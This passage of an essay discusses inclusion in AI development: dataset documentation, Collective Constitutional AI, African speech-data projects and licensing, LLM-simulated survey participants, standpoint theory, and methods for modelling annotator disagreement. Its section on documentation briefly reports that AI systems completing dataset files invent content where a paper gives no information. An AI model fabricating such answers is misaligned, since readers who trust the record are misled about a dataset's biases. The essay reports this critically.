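Many developers share datasets without documenting them. According to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), 71.5% of 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing them, had no documentation page. The pages that do exist tend to describe the contents rather than the people. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) found that pages for the site's 100 most downloaded datasets focused on the data and its structure.

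In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, first published in 2023, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets on four sites. Ninety-five pages described tasks people had already used the data for. Of the 38 datasets about people, only two had any information about consent, and none had an analysis of how the dataset might affect those people. The sites' forms made a large difference, as every dataset had licence terms on the two sites whose forms included a field for them, compared with about half on Hugging Face.

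More recent figures are better but uneven. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) describes a human check of 102 papers that introduced datasets. Of these, 93% explained how annotators had worked, but only 43% gave any information about who the annotators were. Among another 500 papers, read only by an AI model, 30% gave such information. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, now requires a machine-readable file on such matters with every dataset submitted.

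That rule will probably get more boxes filled, as the licence forms did, but the answers won't necessarily be true. Arda and colleagues tested AI systems that complete the file from a paper, and found that they tended to write something even where the paper gave no information. An invented paragraph about a dataset's biases is worse than a blank, because a reader who sees a blank at least knows to ask.

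There is less evidence on whether anyone uses the documents. In a 2021 experiment, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and gave 11 of them a datasheet for it. Those 11 consulted the datasheet, and they raised ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. That is encouraging, but the engineers had no product to ship and were thinking aloud in front of a researcher.

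Documentation mainly helps with first-order exclusion, in which people misapply sound resources. A buyer who reads that none of a toxicity filter's annotators knew African American Language has a reason not to trust the filter on text in that language. A datasheet can also record that a category is missing, but this doesn't give the people who need the category the power to add it.

### Writing a chatbot's rules in public

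Participatory design began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, when researchers and trade unions worked together on the computer systems that employers were introducing. Organisers identify the people a system will affect, ask them what the problem is, and bring them back to judge successive versions. Identifying those people can be hard. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a language model that helps doctors write clinical notes, which affects patients who never use it, as well as their families and insurers.

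Constitutional AI suits this approach because anyone can suggest a written principle. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race with the survey company's tools, and they screened out people who had not read about or discussed generative AI.

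The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start, and each participant had to vote on 30 before adding one. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, offensive, irrelevant and nonsensical statements, which left 275.

To choose among the statements, the researchers used software that divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other, so a statement needed support in both groups to score highly, even if one group was twice as large as the other.

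| | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 95% | 60% | 83% | 0.57 |
| Statement 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |

The first statement is more popular, but the second ranks higher because neither group dislikes it much. The actual cut-off was about 0.72, which a statement could reach if roughly 85% of each group agreed. The researchers merged and reworded the successful statements into 75 principles.

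They then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. The difference was comparatively large for disability. That fits the public's principles, which included making answers accessible to people with disabilities, a subject not specifically covered in Anthropic's list. General ability hardly differed, with scores of 85.6% and 85.2% on school mathematics. Raters found the two models about equally helpful, though they rated Anthropic's slightly more harmless. The researchers trained only one model on each list, so some of these differences may come from chance variation in training.

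The public's model was also 2 to 3 percentage points worse at reproducing Americans' political opinions, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for impartiality, so they may have preferred a model that matched their opinions less closely.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses this, since either group can block a principle, but it protects only minorities large and distinct enough for the software to put in their own group. If 95% of each group agree with a statement that would harm the remaining 5%, the statement scores 0.90 and passes easily.

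The researchers' starting statements included one about respecting non-Western perspectives and another about prioritising marginalised communities, but neither is among the final 75 principles. Anthropic's own list had four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures. The participants may have thought that their general principles on equal treatment covered these people, but a vote among Americans is a poor way to find out what users in countries such as Indonesia need.

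### Consultation without power

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, the last of which requires lasting relationships and a real share of power. They warn of "participation-washing", in which a company takes people's labour or advice and presents it as their consent.

The Polis participants could propose rules for the chatbot, but they could not decide whether the company should build it or require the company to use their rules in a product. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients got variables removed from Smart Check but could not stop the project. The Scandinavian unions had more power because they could bargain with the employer.

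Consultation can still be worth having. The public's principles included disabled people, whom the company's list had overlooked, and this did not require giving participants a veto. But the organisers have to be honest about what they are offering. They can test this by asking whether the project would go ahead unchanged if the participants said no, in which case it is a consultation.

Participation can correct second-order exclusion, a gap in the shared resources, if participants can add concepts or categories rather than only vote on existing ones. It seldom corrects third-order exclusion, because the organisers have usually decided the system's purpose before they invite anyone.

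### Thousands of hours of African speech

Masakhane (roughly "we build together" in isiZulu), a research network founded in 2019 to work on African languages, made participants into researchers. For a 2020 paper led by Wilhelmina Nekoto, speakers with no formal training in the field helped collect texts, produce translations and judge the results. The network published machine translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages, with human evaluations for about a third of them.

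African Next Voices is a much larger effort to record speech. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes it as a consortium led by Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria, with support from the Gates Foundation. It aims to provide tens of thousands of hours of recordings in up to 20 languages. The table lists three of its collections.

| | Kenya | South Africa | Mali |
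|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 5 | 7 | 1 (Bambara) |
| Hours of speech | 3,005 | About 3,000 | 612 |
| Speakers | 4,677 | 2,353 | 512 |

*Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on the new South African recordings reduced its word error rate from 223% to 13% for Setswana and from 190% to 12% for Xitsonga. Word error rate is the number of words the program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100% if the program adds enough words.

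More training data usually reduced errors. Increasing it from 50 hours to 250 lowered the error rate for isiXhosa from 39.6% to 24.2%, though Tshivenda had no gain after 150 hours. The kind of speech also affected accuracy. A model trained on an older collection, in which people only read aloud, had an error rate of 14% on similar recordings but 71% on the new ones, which include people answering questions in their own words. A model trained on the new collection had error rates of 24% on similar recordings and 29% on the older ones.

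These are large gains, but the system's testers resemble the people who trained it. In South Africa, speakers over 50 supplied only about one in 200 of the Setswana recordings and none of the isiNdebele ones. Wanzare, Amol and colleagues (2026), in *AfriVoices-KE*, report that the Kenyan project aimed for at least 15% of contributors from each age group, but those known to be over 40 made up only about 5% in total, although many contributors' ages are missing. About 64% had been to college or university, and under 3% had only primary schooling. The recording app also failed on many older, cheaper phones. The project has the least speech from people who find reading difficult, although voice services should be most useful to them.

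Even a perfect transcript would not help a Setswana speaker much if her clinic then classified her symptoms using a list that had no category for them.

### Who controls the recordings

Both the Kenyan and South African collections carry the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which lets anyone use them, including for profit, as long as they credit the source. The Kenyan project also asks users to fill in a request form and prohibits surveillance, discrimination and exploitation. The South African team has a statement against uses such as voice cloning. These extra conditions may be hard to enforce because, as Marivate and colleagues note, the licence prohibits additional legal restrictions.

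Open licences help researchers in poorer countries, who often can't afford restricted data, but they give the speakers no share of later profits. The Kenyan project paid speakers 2,000 shillings, about $16, for each hour of accepted recordings. If every hour earned that rate, the 4,677 speakers together received less than $50,000, or about $10 each. A foreign company can build a product with their recordings and owe them nothing more. Marivate and colleagues chose the open licence, yet they write that such licences can undermine community ownership.

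Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, kept control of the speech data it collected. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori for it in ten days, according to Karen Hao's 2022 account in *MIT Technology Review*. That was enough to build a speech recogniser that was about 86% accurate. Te Hiku turned down an approach from an American data company and released its material under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Under this licence, Te Hiku looks after the recordings on behalf of the people they came from, does not treat them as property to sell, and grants access only for purposes that benefit those people.

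The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, express a similar idea for Indigenous data in general. They complement the earlier FAIR principles, which call for scientific data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A scientist could meet all the FAIR requirements with recordings that a community never wanted to share, whereas under CARE the community has the authority to decide. But CARE is a statement of principles, so a community still needs a contract, a law or physical possession of the data to enforce it.

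*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project that translated more than 5,000 sentences of Oshindonga, a language variety in Namibia, but could not release them because no licence would have benefited the people who made them. The Esethu licence is an attempt to solve this problem. Researchers and African companies can use data released under it free of charge, while companies from elsewhere pay a fee, which must go towards collecting more data in the same language through a local partner.

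The first Esethu dataset contains about ten hours of isiXhosa, read by eight people. Rajab and colleagues project that fees could expand it to 893 hours in a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of what the dataset cost to make and grows by 20% a quarter. On those figures, a year's fees would come to about 16% of the original cost, enough to add less than two hours. The projection must therefore depend on something else, such as a large number of customers.

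Communities can also gain control at lower cost by adapting an existing model than by building one. Abiri and Towfigh argue that minorities cannot afford their own large models, but Marivate and colleagues adapted a speech model on a single machine with two graphics processors. A community that does this still depends on whoever made the original. In 2023 Te Hiku's staff objected that OpenAI had trained Whisper on more than 1,300 hours of Māori speech from the web. The Kaitiakitanga licence protects recordings that Te Hiku holds, but it can do little to protect those held elsewhere.

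Of these practices, only community control can address third-order exclusion, because a group that owns its data can reject a system's purpose and set its own. But this control extends only to the systems the group runs, so a welfare office that uses someone else's model can continue as before.

### Refusing to be included

Anna Lauren Hoffmann argues in *Terms of Inclusion* (2021) that efforts to include people often leave designers in control of the system and its purpose. Inclusion can also make some groups easier to watch. For example, better data on darker-skinned faces makes a face recogniser fairer by the usual tests, but also more effective when police use it on darker-skinned people.

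Data collection can itself be intrusive. The South African project checked contributors' identity documents and faces to prevent fraud, and many Kenyan participants did not want to give their ID and phone numbers. The projects asked for these details for ordinary reasons, such as paying people, and kept them separate from the recordings. But someone with cause to fear the authorities might still reasonably decline to take part.

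The best reply to Hoffmann is that staying out can deprive people of technology they need. A program with an error rate of 223% is no use to a Setswana speaker who needs a doctor's advice by phone, and her neighbours' refusal to record would leave her without a better one. She may well want the clinic to understand her and the police not to, which is a reason to restrict what people may do with the recordings. Where nobody can enforce such restrictions, refusal is a reasonable choice, and developers should not treat it as a shortage of data to be solved with more money.

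### Who speaks for the community?

Giving power to a community usually means giving it to particular people. In Kenya, the project recruited speakers mainly through local mobilisers, many of them respected figures or community leaders. This helped build trust but also let those leaders influence who took part. Despite a target of equal numbers of men and women, 60% of the Somali contributors were men.

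Some choices favoured dominant groups within each language. The Kenyan team prioritised dialects common in formal media, such as the Dholuo of Luo radio stations. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) reports that the Malian project gave up some regional accents and switching between languages to get uniform data that would make training easier. These are sensible ways to get a first system working, but a Bambara recogniser can end up serving speakers of rural dialects as poorly as an English one serves Bambara speakers.

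Taboos are harder to handle. Community leaders and native speakers helped the Kenyan team avoid offence in its questions about health. But if elders decided which subjects were unsuitable, the recordings could lack the words a young woman needs to describe a miscarriage.

None of this justifies leaving the decisions to a foreign company, which would know even less about such divisions. A community body can reserve seats for women, young people and speakers of smaller dialects, publish its decisions and let individuals withdraw their own recordings. Licences such as Esethu's should face the same scrutiny, because a company has control if it sets the fee and picks the local partner without answering to the speakers.

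### Simulated participants

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so some researchers and companies ask a language model to answer in participants' place. A researcher might tell the model to answer as a 60-year-old blind woman, then repeat this with other identities until they have enough replies for a survey.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested the practice with 3,200 people, 16 identities and four models from 2023. They collected free-text answers to the same questions from members of a group, outsiders imagining what a member would say, and models prompted to answer as a member. They then used six measures of similarity to check whether the models' answers were more similar to the members' or the outsiders'.

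Wang and colleagues asked language models to answer as members of particular groups. When asked what life is like for such a person, the models sounded significantly more like outsiders than like members of the group in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. Asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 talked about not being able to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text, which seldom records who wrote it, so a sentence that mentions blindness may well come from a sighted person. They found no such effect for more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a post was toxic.

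They also argue that models make groups seem more uniform than they are, because training rewards the most likely answer and so discourages variety. Using a name typical of a group instead of a label such as "Black man" made the answers more realistic, and raising the randomness setting made them more varied, but neither removed the problem.

The four models are old, but the concern remains. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reviews earlier work in which simulated answers varied less than real ones and simulations of minority groups tended towards caricature. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compares simulated people with individual respondents to two large surveys and finds that the simulations match the answers but not the respondents. In a September 2026 report cited in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026),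 the Pew Research Center asked whether AI can stand in for human survey-takers and answered "not really".

Simulation can catch a confusing question before a survey goes out or spare people from reading abusive posts, and Wang and colleagues accept it as a supplement in such cases. Better models may also predict a group's average answer quite accurately. But people take part to tell developers what they do not already know, and to object if they need to. If a model trained on everything published by February 2020 had simulated a thousand patients with mild COVID-19, it would very likely have shown them all recovering in about two weeks and missed long COVID.

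## Evaluation that takes account of social position

Even if people help record speech or write a chatbot's rules, someone has to decide whether the finished system works. Evaluators usually compare its outputs with a set of right answers and assume that any careful annotator could supply them. Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers and social scientists have developed since the 1970s, gives a reason to doubt this assumption. Its defenders argue that some people are better placed than others to answer certain questions, and that institutions often fail to ask those people.

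### What standpoint theorists claim

Standpoint theory grew out of the Marxist idea that workers can understand capitalism in ways that factory owners cannot. In a 1983 essay, the political theorist Nancy Hartsock extended this idea to women, basing her argument on the different work that men and women do, especially in raising children. In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) reviews the long debate that followed and separates the claims the theory depends on from those that critics have attributed to it.

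Evaluation that takes account of social position depends on the claim that knowledge is socially situated. People's work, their dealings with those who have power over them, and the concepts available to them all affect what they notice and can explain. For example, a landlord and a tenant know different things about the same damp flat.

A standpoint is more than a social position. The tenant has a position as soon as she moves in. She begins to develop a standpoint when she compares notes with her neighbours, works out that the landlord repairs only the flats of people who threaten to sue, and realises why the housing office has no record of the damp. Hartsock thought that even the people hurt by such patterns had to organise to see them. Marginalised people can also absorb a society's dominant ideas, so Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, warns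 against accepting whatever they believe. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, say that outsiders can reach a standpoint too, but only by working with members of the group to develop it.

The most disputed claim is that a marginal position can give someone an advantage. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins pointed to Black women who worked as domestic servants for white families and had to understand their employers' world as well as their own. Wylie illustrates this with Barbara Neely's novel *Blanche on the Lam*, in which a Black housekeeper in North Carolina works out that her employers are covering up a murder. The family talks in front of Blanche as if she were not there. She also empties their bins, and she checks what she learns with a friend who knows the local Black community and, through it, the white one. She has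 more evidence than the police and no reason to believe the family's view of itself. The philosopher Sandra Harding, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, argued more broadly that research starting from women's lives gives a less distorted account of men's lives too.

Blanche is fictional, so her case can illustrate the claim but not prove it. Wylie also accepts that the advantage has limits, citing the philosopher Uma Narayan's point that oppressed people often lack access to education and therefore the means to explain their situation. For example, workers in a Mexican export factory may know exactly how managers squeeze more work out of them, but not why the company moved the factory there.

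### From standpoints to AI systems

The same argument applies to AI. A benefits claimant who uses an automated system learns which question on the form has no truthful answer and which letter arrives after the deadline stated in it. The developers' logs contain her answer but not the reason it is misleading. If nobody with her knowledge helps evaluate the system, the evaluators will probably miss these faults, and tests they build from the logs will miss them too. Developers therefore have a reason to ask her even if they care only about accuracy and not about fairness.

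Fazelpour and Fleisher accept standpoint theory, but note that a similar conclusion is supported by the weaker view that people in different social positions have different evidence.

This argument supports letting affected people help to judge a system, but not treating their verdict as final. Like the factory workers, the claimant may be wrong about causes. She may think the model flagged her because of her surname when the cause was a change of address, and a statistician with the records of 10,000 claimants could check. Giving her the final say would require a further argument that she is the better judge of that question.

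### Who has the standpoint?

Critics have long accused standpoint theorists of essentialism, the belief that all members of a group share a fixed nature, and of holding that oppressed people automatically know better. Wylie doubts that anyone has defended either view. Harding herself criticised the use of psychoanalysis to explain how women think. She pointed out that the traits it attributed to women closely resembled those other writers considered typical of both African men and African women, so being raised by a mother could hardly explain them.

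AI developers can reintroduce essentialism when they use a recruitment platform to filter annotators by race or disability and then treat everyone who ticks the box as an authority. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn that these developers may miss the knowledge they wanted while feeling confident that they have included it. They recommend that developers work with community leaders, experts and advocacy groups, who are more likely to have thought collectively about the problem.

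But simply including people from a group can also help. Wylie describes how archaeologists, mostly women, began in the late 1980s to ask neglected questions about gender in past societies. Nearly half of those at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed affiliation with feminism, yet their work challenged sexist assumptions in almost every active area of archaeology. They belonged to the first cohorts in which more than 20% of archaeologists were women. Wylie thinks their presence unsettled the field's ideas about gender even where they had no feminist standpoint. Developers who cannot find an advocacy group therefore still have reason to recruit more widely.

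Disagreement within groups is a harder problem. Even in the "lynching tree" conversation, 30% of Black raters did not call the exchange unsafe. The speakers of African American Language who judged stereotypes in web text agreed with each other no more often than chance. A standpoint theorist can reply that some members have not achieved the standpoint, and sometimes that will be true. But if disagreeing with the expected answer is enough to show that someone lacks the standpoint, no evidence could count against the theory, and whoever chose the expected answer would hold the real power.

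Evaluators therefore need another way to confirm that a person has the advantage. Wylie asks whether the person's account fits the evidence in detail, agrees with other well-established knowledge and explains what happened. Developers could apply this to coded insults by asking annotators what 50 phrases mean and comparing their answers with how people on the forum use them. An annotator who gets 45 right deserves more weight on the next phrase than one who gets 25, whatever their backgrounds.

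This works only where someone can check the answers, so it cannot establish whether an insult is bad enough to remove. It also relies on the checkers' own idea of evidence, which may itself be at fault. The prisoner who worked out that Dotson's cave was larger than anyone supposed would have failed any test set by the other prisoners. Using advocacy groups avoids that problem but raises the question of who chose them, which also arose with community leaders in the Kenyan speech project.

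### When disagreement is useful

Fazelpour and Fleisher use the term "perspectival homogenization" for what happens when developers unjustifiably suppress relevant disagreement. They specify "relevant" because they do not think every minority opinion should be preserved. They expect diversity to help most when a task is complex, uncertain, or requires knowledge that comes from a particular situation. It may add little to a routine task such as counting the cars in a photograph.

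They reject the common view that disagreement matters only for subjective questions. Doctors disagree about clinical data even though there is a fact about what is wrong with the patient. In another of their examples, an evaluator sees that a chatbot's harmless-looking answer would identify someone if a reader combined it with a dataset her colleagues don't know exists. She is right about a matter of fact, but a majority vote would discard her judgment as an outlier.

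Disagreement can improve a judgement. People who expect a challenge prepare better arguments and look harder for flaws in the other side's. Groups whose members disagree do better on some logic puzzles, even though each member mainly defends their own answer. Disagreement is also evidence about how far to trust a result. A hospital should have less confidence in a model trained on X-ray labels if the radiologists who supplied them often disagreed.

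Most of these benefits require people to exchange reasons, which annotators working alone cannot do. Fazelpour and Fleisher criticize newer methods for the same reason, because they look for statements both sides can accept without letting the sides talk to each other. This is also true of much of the Polis experiment. They suggest asking annotators for reasons as well as labels, or showing people a dissenter's reasons.

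They base their case on philosophy and on research about groups in general, and did not test it on an AI project. Discussion can also do harm, because the evaluator who noticed the privacy risk might give way to five confident colleagues, particularly if one is her manager. Developers can limit this by recording everyone's first answer privately and keeping it whatever the group decides.

### Scores by group

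The simplest way to take social position into account is to calculate a system's score separately for each group, as Buolamwini and Gebru did in *Gender Shades*.

Evaluators should publish every group's score as well as the gap between groups, because the gap can close when results for the better-served group get worse. But evaluators calculate these scores against answers they assume are right, so even equal scores mean little if the people affected dispute those answers.

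### Predicting each annotator

Perspectivist annotation keeps annotators' differing labels instead of merging them. An older approach, based on a statistical method from 1979, assumes that each example has one true label and estimates each annotator's reliability from the pattern of answers. An annotator who is the only one to recognise a coded insult may therefore get a lower reliability estimate.

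Xu and Jurgens describe two main ways to predict each annotator's answer. In the first, a shared model processes the text, and a separate final layer for each annotator predicts that person's label. In the second, the model learns a short list of numbers that summarises each annotator's labelling habits and combines it with the text. The second works better with thousands of annotators who each label only a few examples. If a model gives a 90% chance that Ana will call a post harmful, 20% for Ben and 30% for Chloe, the developer can report all three, average them to about 47%, or use only the prediction for Ana because the post is about her community.

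These predictions are least accurate for the people whose views the method should protect. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets in which annotators rated texts. They gave each annotator a disagreement score, the average share of other annotators who answered differently about the same texts. They measured the algorithms' squared error, as a fraction of its largest possible value, on answers not used in training.

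The squared error of the predictions rose by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033) for each standard deviation by which an annotator disagreed more than others in the same dataset. On a scale from 0 to 100, that is an increase of 250. If predictions for a typical annotator were off by about 20 points, predictions for an annotator who disagreed one standard deviation more would be off by about 25.

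The number of labels an annotator had supplied made no detectable difference to the quality of the predictions. This suggests that dissenters won't get better predictions just by labeling more, although Lowmanstone and colleagues compared different annotators and did not test what happens when the same person labels more.

Some of the annotators who disagreed most may have been careless, which would make their answers hard to predict. The study doesn't distinguish them from people with a consistent minority view. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset makers who want better predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement, but they did not test this. Such guidelines might improve predictions, but predictions would also improve if annotators stopped reporting what they thought.

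### Juries and group weights

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, simulates a vote by a panel of annotators. The developer chooses how many jurors come from each group, and the model predicts each juror's vote from the text and from that annotator's habits and demographic group. In the invented example used earlier, 80% of the targeted group and 30% of everyone else would call a remark harmful. If the targeted group has four of the twelve seats, the remark gets an average of 5.6 votes for "harmful". With five seats, the average is 6.1, just over half.

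This makes the choice of jury explicit, which an ordinary majority vote does not. But the jurors are simulated, so they cannot explain a vote or object to the question. Their votes are at least based on real people's labels, unlike a chatbot's guess at what a blind woman would say.

Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, predict the judgements of groups, which requires less private information about annotators. Their model converts a post into numbers and makes one adjustment for the annotator's group and another for the group the post targets. It can then estimate how likely, say, Latino annotators are to call a post about Asian people toxic. The final estimate is a weighted average:

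P(toxic) = sum over annotator groups *a* of [weight of *a* for target *t* × P(toxic according to *a*, for target *t*)]

The weights for each target add up to 1, and a developer can change them without retraining the model. For the tests, Gupta and colleagues put all the weight on annotators from the targeted group. They compared their model with one that added the annotator's group to the text as extra words and one that considered only the targeted group. The table shows each model's recall, the share of toxic posts it caught, on YouTube, Twitter and Reddit.

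| Model | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 53% | 70% | 55% | 57% | 17 points |
| Annotator's group added as words | 42% | 64% | 41% | 41% | 23 points |
| Targeted group only | 32% | 61% | 36% | 40% | 29 points |

The new model narrowed the gap while improving every group's score. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that also penalises false alarms, averaged 0.65 across groups, compared with 0.55 and 0.49 for the other two models. When a program predicted which group each post targeted, as would be necessary on a real platform, the new model's F1 fell to 0.59 and its gap widened to 20 points, but it still did better than the others.

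Part of this advantage was to be expected, because the model that ignored annotators' groups had little chance of predicting how those groups would differ. The results show how well the models reproduce annotators' labels, not whether the annotators were right. Keeping every person's label instead of one label per group hardly changed the average F1 (0.65 versus 0.64), so these results are only weak evidence for preserving disagreement within groups.

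The dataset had seven racial groups, but Gupta and colleagues left out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander people because too few examples had both annotators and targets from these groups. As a result, a method for giving minorities more weight could not be applied to the smallest ones. Recruiting more annotators from these groups could help, as could asking a few of their members to examine the system directly.

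### Asking annotators to explain themselves

When researchers predict annotators' answers from their demographic group, they have to guess how the group relates to the answer. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) instead asked annotators to explain how their identity had influenced their labels, a method they call reflexive annotating. Thirty online workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. Finally, they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with the relevant parts of their identity and explained the connection.

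The relevant part of a person's identity changed with the task. One Black woman cited her gender for the job advertisement and her ethnicity for the beauty products. Another called the job advertisement "very fair", but noticed on reflection that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual speakers. An ordinary rating would have recorded only her first answer. She also criticised the beauty advertisement for making people on low incomes feel excluded, but tagged the comment "Gender", so an analysis of the tags alone would have missed her point about income.

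The method demands a lot from workers. Of five interviewed afterwards, one described painful childhood memories and another felt guilty about being privileged. Some workers wrote almost nothing, which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a decision to hold back, though haste or confusion could also explain it. The researchers excluded two people who answered in Spanish because they could not interpret the answers reliably, which is a weakness in a study of overlooked perspectives.

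Workers took 32 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, or about £2.40 per text. At that rate, 10,000 labels would cost £24,000 in wages, though practised workers would be faster. Arzberger and colleagues suggest saving the method for high-stakes or morally complicated cases. They did not train a model on the answers, so their study doesn't show whether the explanations would improve one.

### Putting a number on epistemic unfairness

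The methods so far help evaluators judge a system's outputs. Quaresmini and colleagues propose measuring how a system treats people as knowers. They define a deficit as the gap between the ideal condition (*I**) and the actual one (*I*):

deficit = |*I** − *I*|

For testimonial injustice, *I** is how reliable a speaker is and *I* is how much credibility they receive. Suppose tenants' reports of damp are correct 90% of the time, whatever their first language. If a housing office believes 85% of the reports from native speakers and 60% of those from other tenants, the credibility deficits are 5 and 30 percentage points. Under the formula, believing someone too much counts the same as believing them too little, so an auditor would need to record which occurred.

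Quaresmini and colleagues borrow measures of income inequality to describe how credibility, attention or opportunity is spread across people. One of these, the Hoover index, is the share of the total that would have to move for everyone to have the same amount. If four tenants get 40, 30, 20 and 10 minutes of an official's time, 20 of the 100 minutes would have to move, so the index is 0.2. Equal shares are not always the right goal, since a tenant whose ceiling has collapsed may need the full 40 minutes.

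The measures were tested in a simulation of 100 social media users split into two equal groups. Boosting a random half of the users made attention more unequal overall than boosting one of the groups did, but boosting one group divided attention more along group lines. An auditor who looked only at overall inequality would therefore have preferred the policy that favoured one group. This is a good reason to use several measures, but a simulation can't show that any of them detects injustice on a real platform.

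*I** is difficult to find, and Quaresmini and colleagues call the choice of proxies a central challenge. For example, an auditor who relied on medical records in May 2020 would have rated Long COVID patients as unreliable, and so would have measured a deficit close to zero for doctors who disbelieved them.

### Does lived experience find faults that others miss?

Some of the best evidence comes from individual cases. Patients documented lingering COVID symptoms before a journal article confirmed how common they were. Glenn Rodriguez found the question that seemed to have raised his COMPAS score. Xu and Jurgens also cite a 2019 study in which community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. The insiders would be more likely to know what the local slang meant, though the difference alone doesn't prove they were right.

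A serious weakness of these examples is that people remember the cases in which the outsiders were right. Parents who believed that a vaccine had caused their child's autism were also reasoning from experience, but large studies have refuted them. Their mistake fits Narayan's point about the limits of a marginal position. People who live with a problem know in detail what happens to them, but they know much less about causes that only a comparison with other people could reveal.

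The larger annotation studies mostly measure whether groups give different labels, or how well a model predicts those labels, which does not establish who noticed a real fault. A direct test would give claimants, caseworkers and randomly chosen adults equal time with the same benefits chatbot. Reviewers would check every reported fault without knowing who had reported it, then count the confirmed faults that only one group had found. The reviewers should include claimants, because others might not recognize some of the faults.

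The evidence is therefore strong enough to justify asking affected people to test a system, which does little harm if they turn out to be wrong, but it gives weaker support for letting their answers overrule everyone else's.

### How much weight each group gets

Once an evaluator knows what each group thinks, someone still has to combine the answers. A platform might, for example, remove a post if the weighted share of people who find it harmful is above 50%. One post contains a remark, which 80% of the targeted group and 30% of everyone else call harmful. Another is a joke between two members of that group, which 20% of the group and 60% of everyone else call harmful.

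| Weight on the targeted group | Remark | Joke |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (its share of annotators) | 35%, stays | 56%, removed |
| 50% (equal weight for insiders and outsiders) | 55%, removed | 40%, stays |
| 100% (the setting Gupta and colleagues tested) | 80%, removed | 20%, stays |

The people and their opinions are the same in every row, but both decisions change between the first row and the second. Better predictions would make the percentages more accurate without showing which row to use.

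Gupta and colleagues list several possible grounds for choosing weights, including the targeted group's knowledge, equality between groups, a platform's rules and expertise in the task. These grounds can conflict. If the targeted group deserves more weight because it understands the remark better, that weight should depend on the topic and fall if its members turn out to be wrong about what such remarks mean. If it deserves more weight because it suffers the harm, such mistakes matter less, but other people who could be harmed, including someone whose joke is deleted, also have a claim. A post about how a religious minority treats its gay members may affect two vulnerable groups that want opposite decisions.

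Developers who don't discuss weights still use them, because a majority vote gives each group influence that depends on its share of the annotators. Choosing weights openly is better, but it doesn't guarantee a good choice. Gupta and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to give a privileged group even more influence. They want platforms to disclose their weights, and point out that running a model with different weights shows whose views the current ones favour. That would give users something specific to dispute, but the platform, a regulator or the users themselves would still have to decide whether the joke stays up.
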